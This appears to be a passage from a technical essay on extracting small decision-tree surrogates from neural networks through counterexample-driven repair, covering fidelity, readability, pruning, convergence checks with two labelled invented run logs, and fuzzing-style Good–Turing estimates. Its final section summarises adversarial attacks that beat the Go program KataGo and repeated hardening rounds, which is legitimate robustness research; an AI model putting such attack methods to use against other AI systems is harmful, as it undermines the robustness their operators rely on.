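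A faster method from the same paper is itself a refinement loop with an exact oracle. It samples 1,000 cells (small boxes in which the forest's answer cannot change) from a region and makes the split that best separates their classes. If all the sampled cells have the same class, a solver either proves that the whole region has that class or finds a cell of another class, in which case splitting continues. The loop always ends with an exact tree. On average the tree had 20% more leaves than the smallest exact tree, and the method took 0.28 seconds instead of 234. Greedy splitting thus made the trees somewhat larger than necessary, but requiring them to match the forest on every input increased their size far more.

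### What small trees lose

For controllers, researchers usually measure what a small tree loses in reward instead of fidelity. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* compares VIPER with a solver that searches directly for the tree with the highest reward. Both were limited to seven splits and two hours. On this scale a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1:

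| Task | VIPER | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Direct search came close to 1 on 8 of the 13 tasks, which suggests that well-chosen small trees are often good enough. On the larger frozen lake, VIPER used some of its leaves to copy the source policy in an area that its own tree never reached. The XOR result is partly due to VIPER's greedy tree learner, since such learners are known to perform poorly on XOR. The solver ran out of time on tic-tac-toe.

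On 3D navigation, a tree needed 68 splits to copy the source policy exactly, while a tree with seven splits achieved the same reward. The other 61 splits are unnecessary for someone who only wants a good controller, but they may interest someone auditing the source policy because they record choices that the small tree does not reproduce.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) makes a similar comparison with exact copies. In one maze, a tree 25 times smaller than the exact copy kept 76% of the value. On six other models, smaller trees kept more than 90%. But on two models, including tic-tac-toe, the method's tree used more splits than the exact copy to reach the optimal value, even though the method is designed to find small trees.

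Some of the complexity in a source policy is unnecessary even for the policy itself. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) trained policies to make an item that requires other items first. Trees that VIPER extracted from an optimal policy had a depth of 6.0, while trees learned directly earned the same reward with an average depth of 3.9. Nothing had discouraged needless complexity in the source policy, and VIPER copied it, as a counterexample loop would.

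### What people can read

All of these papers treat small trees as readable without testing them on people. The few experiments with human readers suggest that readability depends on more than the number of nodes.

In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues had people answer questions using decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and *oblique* rules, which test weighted sums of features. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, even though a table that lists every combination of conditions can be longer than the equivalent tree.

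In a 2016 study by Piltaver and colleagues, 69 people answered 98 questions about classification trees. The depth of the deepest leaf a person had to consult affected a question's difficulty most, more than the number of leaves in the tree.

Lage and colleagues ran online experiments with sets of if-then rules in 2019. Longer rule sets slowed people down, and newly defined concepts slowed them down more. Repeating the same terms had little effect.

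These results are fairly encouraging for surrogates that grow by local patches. If a patch adds ten splits in one part of the tree, people who trace a case elsewhere never see them. The whole tree can still be hard to understand. In the 19-split tree for the 3-of-5 network, classifying one input takes about four tests on average and never more than five, but a reader has to compare most of the branches to notice that the tree checks whether at least three of the five inputs are true.

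The same results suggest that richer conditions may make a surrogate harder to read, since the reader has to learn each m-of-n test or weighted sum as a new concept. None of the three studies tested automata or gave people a surrogate that had grown through many rounds of repair. We can still only guess how large such a surrogate can get before people can no longer use it.

### Limits and pruning

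The simplest remedy is a size limit, like TREPAN's 15 internal nodes. It guarantees a small surrogate, but once the surrogate reaches the limit, a new repair has to replace an old one or fail. The limit also works better if the learner accounts for it from the start.

Topin and colleagues built a task to show that the best policy for a tree can depend on its depth. A car drives 50 units along a three-lane road. Lane 1 gives 10% less reward than the others but has no potholes, while each pothole hit in lanes 2 and 3 subtracts 5 points. A deep tree can weave between lanes 2 and 3 to avoid potholes, but a very shallow one should stay in lane 1 and collect 45 points. If the deep tree is cut down to a single leaf that selects lane 2, the car hits about 17 potholes and scores roughly −33. VIPER's shallow trees did badly because they imitated the weaving.

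Pruning after each round doesn't reduce fidelity or undo repairs if it removes only splits that cannot affect the output. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) prunes splits whose threshold lies outside the feature's range and splits whose outcome an earlier split has already decided. For example, if an input has passed the test x ≤ 0.5, a later test of x ≤ 0.6 is redundant. This kind of pruning can't shrink a tree in which every split affects the output.

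Pruning that gives up fidelity for a smaller surrogate can undo repairs. Suppose the loop has found the exact 19-split tree for the 3-of-5 network, and the pruning rule keeps only splits that each correct at least 2% of inputs. The last fourteen splits together correct six of the 32 inputs, or about 1.3% per split, so the rule removes them all. Fidelity falls back to 81.25%, the search finds the same six counterexamples again, and the cycle repeats.

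Vidal and colleagues' pruning rule has a similar weakness. It deletes splits in regions without training inputs, where a solver is likely to find counterexamples that random sampling missed. Adding the counterexamples to the pruning data protects the repairs, but then pruning can't shrink the tree nearly as much.

A tree doesn't always keep growing. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) reports that on two of four control tasks, the number of leaves generally rose early in training and later fell as the method pruned. Those trees were learning a task directly, so they could drop any detail that didn't earn reward. A surrogate can drop less because it has to reproduce the network's behavior.

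### The smallest surrogate that fits

Another approach is to find, in each round, the smallest surrogate that gets every stored counterexample right, so that later rounds never undo a repair. If the smallest surrogate that matches the network exactly has s splits, it also fits every counterexample, so the hypothesis never needs more than s splits. A failed search is also informative. If a solver proves that no tree with 18 splits fits the stored data, then no tree with 18 splits can match the network.

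The main drawback is computation, because the search is NP-hard in general and has to restart whenever a counterexample arrives. Fidelity can also suffer, since a tiny tree can fit twenty stored points and be wrong nearly everywhere else, so the data should include plenty of ordinary inputs. As with any refit, the tree's shape may change completely, and anyone who has learned to read the old tree then has to learn the new one.

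### Exceptions, richer conditions and abstaining

A short main model with a separate list of exceptions keeps the general pattern visible. For the 3-of-5 network, the tree with five splits and a list of six inputs reproduces the network exactly. The main tree never changes, so repairs cannot damage it. But a list can hide a cause that its exceptions share. All six listed inputs have two or three true values, and none would need listing if the main model could count true values. With numerical features, an exception has to cover a small region, because the exact same input will rarely occur twice.

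If the surrogate's language is the problem, the right remedy is to add m-of-n conditions or weighted sums, or to merge branches. This can increase fidelity and reduce size at the same time, as the table of m-of-n conditions shows. However, richer conditions are harder to read and give the learner far more candidates to choose from. With 30 yes/no features, there are 30 ordinary splits but about 4 × 10¹⁵ m-of-n splits. The standard sample-size bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it grows by a factor of about ten. This is manageable when the network can label as many inputs as needed, but in a small sample the extra candidates increase the risk of fitting chance patterns.

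The surrogate can also abstain in leaves where it often disagrees with the network, but it then classifies fewer inputs. If the five-split tree for the 3-of-5 network abstains in its four least faithful leaves, its fidelity rises from 81.25% on all inputs to 87.5% on the half it still classifies.

Abstaining doesn't always make the surrogate smaller. To abstain on a narrow band of inputs, a tree needs the same extra splits it would need to get the band right. Abstaining saves space only where many small disagreements lie close together and one "don't know" leaf can replace a large, messy part of the tree.

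A related option is to require fidelity only on certain inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that shrink a tree ensemble, adding counterexamples until the smaller ensemble matches the original on every input. One 2026 variant requires a match only on inputs that resemble the data. Another also exempts inputs on which the original ensemble is not confident, which allows further compression. Exempting unlikely inputs probably makes little difference in everyday use, but exempting inputs near the original's decision boundary is riskier for an audit, because borderline applicants are often the ones whose treatment is disputed.

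## How can one tell whether a given run is converging?

One can track from round to round how often the surrogate and the network disagree on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The surrogate's size and the number of counterexamples repaired so far are not enough to show convergence, because a surrogate that gains three leaves in every round may be getting closer to the network or may just be collecting exceptions. Convergence in the strictest sense means that the surrogate equals the network, which requires a proof.

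### Four numbers per round

Before the first round, draw a sample of inputs from the distribution that matters, record the network's output on each, and set the sample aside. Then write down four numbers for every hypothesis:

- *Disagreement*: the number of inputs in the fixed sample on which the hypothesis and the network differ.
- *Search effort*: the number of network queries the search needs to find the next counterexample.
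- *Size*: the number of leaves, states or rules.
- *Returns*: the number of earlier counterexamples that the hypothesis gets wrong again.

Keeping this log takes little compute, because the network has to label the fixed sample only once. With 10,000 inputs and a true disagreement rate of 2%, the measured rate is usually within 0.3 percentage points of the truth. Changes between rounds are easier to detect, since both hypotheses are tested on the same inputs. If a repair fixes the hypothesis's output on 40 inputs and introduces errors on 10, the net gain is 30 with a standard error of about 7.

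The loop must never learn from the fixed sample, even though the sample may contain hundreds of ready-made counterexamples. Anyone who uses them for repair has to draw a new sample.

### Two invented runs

The following two logs are invented. In both, the surrogate is a tree, the fixed sample has 10,000 inputs, and a guided search supplies one counterexample per round. Run A refits the tree each round, using extra inputs sampled around the counterexample, while Run B adds a local patch.

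**Run A (invented)**

| Round | Disagreements | Queries to next counterexample | Leaves | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 815 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 560 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 348 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 214 | 22 | 19 | 0 |
| 6 | 131 | 41 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 82 | 60 | 22 | 0 |
| 8 | 51 | 95 | 23 | 0 |
| 9 | 36 | 130 | 23 | 0 |
| 10 | 31 | 150 | 23 | 0 |

**Run B (invented)**

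| Round | Disagreements | Queries to next counterexample | Leaves | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 610 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 611 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 608 | 27 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 608 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 606 | 80 | 23 | 0 |
| 7 | 606 | 140 | 26 | 0 |
| 8 | 603 | 230 | 29 | 0 |
| 9 | 604 | 390 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 602 | 650 | 35 | 0 |

Run A is converging in the sense that its error is becoming small. Disagreement falls from 12.4% to 0.31%, and the last three trees all have 23 leaves. It is less clear whether disagreement would ever reach zero, because the drop from 36 to 31 disagreements is small enough to be chance. If the next few rounds also stay near 30, the tree has probably come as close to the network as its size limit or its learner allows, and further rounds would help little.

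Disagreement in run B has hardly moved, from 6.12% to 6.02%. Even if that small decline is real, removing the rest at the same rate would take about 540 more rounds and 1,600 more leaves. Someone who looked only at search effort and at whether repaired counterexamples return might still prefer run B, because it has repaired every counterexample, none has come back, and new ones are getting much harder to find.

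The first two columns show that the guided search in run B is much less efficient than random draws. At a disagreement rate of 6%, random draws find a counterexample after about 17 tries on average, while the guided search needs 650. In run A, the guided search is still more efficient by round 10, taking 150 tries where random draws would take about 320.

If disagreement and size both stay level while old counterexamples keep returning, the loop is probably cycling, as in the lending example with one split. If the number of leaves doubles each time the disagreement halves, as with the diagonal boundary, accuracy is converging but the tree will soon be too large to read.

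For a run like B, a sensible next step is to look at the 602 disagreements, since they may have a common cause, as in the 3-of-5 example. Changing the surrogate's language in response counts as learning from the sample, so the next run needs a new sample.

### Old counterexamples as a test

A tree's score on earlier counterexamples does not estimate its fidelity. The last tree in run B gets all nine right, a score of 100%, because the loop repaired the tree until it did, but its fidelity is only about 94%. Before the repairs, the score would have been 0%, because the search selected only inputs that the tree got wrong.

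Old counterexamples are still useful for detecting errors that return after repair. One can also repair only half of the counterexamples and check the other half. If most of those are corrected too, the repairs generalise, at least to the kind of input this search finds. But this test does not measure how often the extracted model and the network disagree on ordinary inputs.

The fixed sample can also become less reliable with reuse, though more slowly. If someone uses it to pick the best of many hypotheses, the chosen hypothesis's score will be slightly too high, because part of its lead is luck. It is safer to keep a second sample for the final score.

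### When counterexamples become rare

A search may find fewer disagreements because few remain, or because it keeps looking in the same places. Software testers face the same problem with *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers often plateau and stop reaching new code. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) mentions research that traces these plateaus to "fuzz blockers", obstacles in the program that the fuzzer cannot get past and that may have plenty of untested code behind them.

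One way to check a search is to change the prediction of a leaf that receives 0.5% of inputs and count how many queries the search needs to find the resulting disagreement. If it needs more than the 200 or so that random draws would, its failure to find disagreements elsewhere is little evidence of convergence. Restarting from different inputs is another easy check, though a restarted search can miss the same disagreements.

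The final check should therefore use a different kind of oracle from the one that drove the repairs. The loop stops when its search finds no counterexample, so failing to find one again with the same search adds almost no information. After a guided search, the check should test the frozen surrogate on the second random sample. If the tree from run A disagrees with the network on 33 of 10,000 new inputs, its true disagreement rate is probably between 0.23% and 0.46%. After a loop driven by random sampling, the check should use a guided search or an exact solver. If the final check leads to another repair, the repaired surrogate needs a fresh check.

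### Estimating what the sample has missed

A random sample can also help estimate how much behaviour nobody has seen yet. The method is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German navy's Enigma machine. Marcel Böhme brought it to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing like an ecologist's search for new species. A "species" can be any kind of behaviour, such as reaching a particular piece of code. If n inputs have produced f₁ species that occurred exactly once, then

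probability that the next input shows a new species ≈ f₁/n.

The reason is simple when each input belongs to a single species. If we remove one of the n inputs at random, its species is missing from the remaining inputs exactly when it was the only input of that species, which has probability f₁/n.

Sorting the 602 disagreements at the end of run B by which of the network's hidden units are on might give 170 different patterns, 90 of which occur only once. The estimate would then be 90/10,000, so a repair that corrected only the patterns already seen would still leave disagreements on about 0.9% of inputs. Counting patterns this way does not use up the fixed sample, as long as the results are not fed back into the loop.

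Fuzzers use the estimate mainly when they have found no error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that in that case the estimate is an upper bound on the probability of exposing an error, because an input that exposes the first error would also show something new. For a surrogate, a simpler bound is usually tighter. If 10,000 random inputs produce no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

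The estimate depends on what is counted as a species. In fuzzing, one input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code, and counting them separately makes the estimate much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that after a day of fuzzing the font library Freetype2, 425 pieces of code had been reached only once, by just 59 inputs. In an equally large batch of further inputs, 58 reached new code. Counting inputs was therefore almost exactly right, while the usual count of pieces of code was about seven times too high. Sorting each disagreement into exactly one kind avoids this overcounting.

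Good–Turing estimation assumes independent inputs from one fixed distribution. Greybox fuzzers violate this because they keep every input that reaches new code and generate variations of it. The variations often reach the same code again, so a species seen once is soon seen many times. The estimate then falls even if the rest of the program is unexplored. Each discovery can also lead to code that earlier inputs had almost no chance of reaching.

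Corrections for this have not worked well so far. Lee and Böhme tested one that counts only species seen once since the fuzzer last kept a new input. On all eight programs, its estimates were on average too low by a factor of at least 100. Another method, which keeps separate counts for each stored input, gave estimates that were too high by a factor of more than ten.

The same thing happens in a refinement loop whose search starts near the last counterexample. It soon finds every known kind of disagreement at least twice, so f₁ and the estimate both drop to zero, even if other disagreements remain elsewhere. Only the random sample should go into the formula.

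### Hardening Go programs against known attacks

Experiments with the board game Go provide unusually good measurements of repeated repair. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human in ordinary play, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human who sees the danger can capture the small group first.

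In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker, so Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against it. The developer added positions from two of these attackers to the training, and Tseng and colleagues attacked the network again.

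They also ran a loop of their own for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved network. About 18% of the network's training games were against the attacker and the rest against itself. These are some of the results, where "visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move:

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
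|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hardening | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on both | same retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024, trained on both | same gift attack | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024, trained on both | new ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| After nine rounds | ninth attacker from the loop | 4,096 | 59% |
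| After nine rounds | ninth attacker from the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | fresh "atari" ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | fresh "atari" ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |

The May 2024 network looks like run B. It could defend almost completely against both known attacks, but a new one still won three games out of four. The nine-round network had made some progress, since the fresh atari attack almost never worked when KataGo searched more. But the ninth attacker won 42% of games even against very deep search, and training all the attackers up to that point had taken only 26% of the computation used to train the network.

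The nine rounds also include a clear case of the search stalling while the network could still be beaten. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat. Someone who stopped after the eighth could have concluded that the network was nearly safe. The ninth attacker, which trained for about three times as long as the eighth, beat both the network it was trained against and every earlier version. Tseng and colleagues think that the weak attackers had got stuck refining the first strategy that worked a little. Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defences.

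Changing the network architecture did not solve the problem either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go instead. The original attack won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, but a version retrained against it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Testing with only the original attack would have made the transformer look almost immune.

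This makes a later result hard to interpret. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It lost 23.91% of 720 games to the original ring attacker, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. However, every game started from one of 24 known ring positions, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network.

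KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments. Ring positions vary in an enormous number of ways, including the size of the ring and the state of the group inside, and they are rare when the program plays itself, so it never learns to handle them well. An attacker finds one or two of the many weaknesses and has little reason to look for more once it is winning. A human can answer all these attacks in the same way, but repairing the network against one variation did not protect it against the next.

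Extracting a surrogate is easier in some respects than training a Go program. The source network immediately gives the right output for any input, while a Go program has to discover good moves through play. A small tree may also allow an exact proof, at least for some leaves, which nobody can produce for KataGo. The win rates do not translate into disagreement rates, because an attacker steers the whole game towards one weak point, and a network that goes wrong in very few ordinary positions can still lose most of its games.

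The warning about old tests applies better here. A tree with ordinary splits that copies the 3-of-5 network has much the same problem as KataGo facing rings, because correcting the tree on one combination of features does little to correct it on the next.
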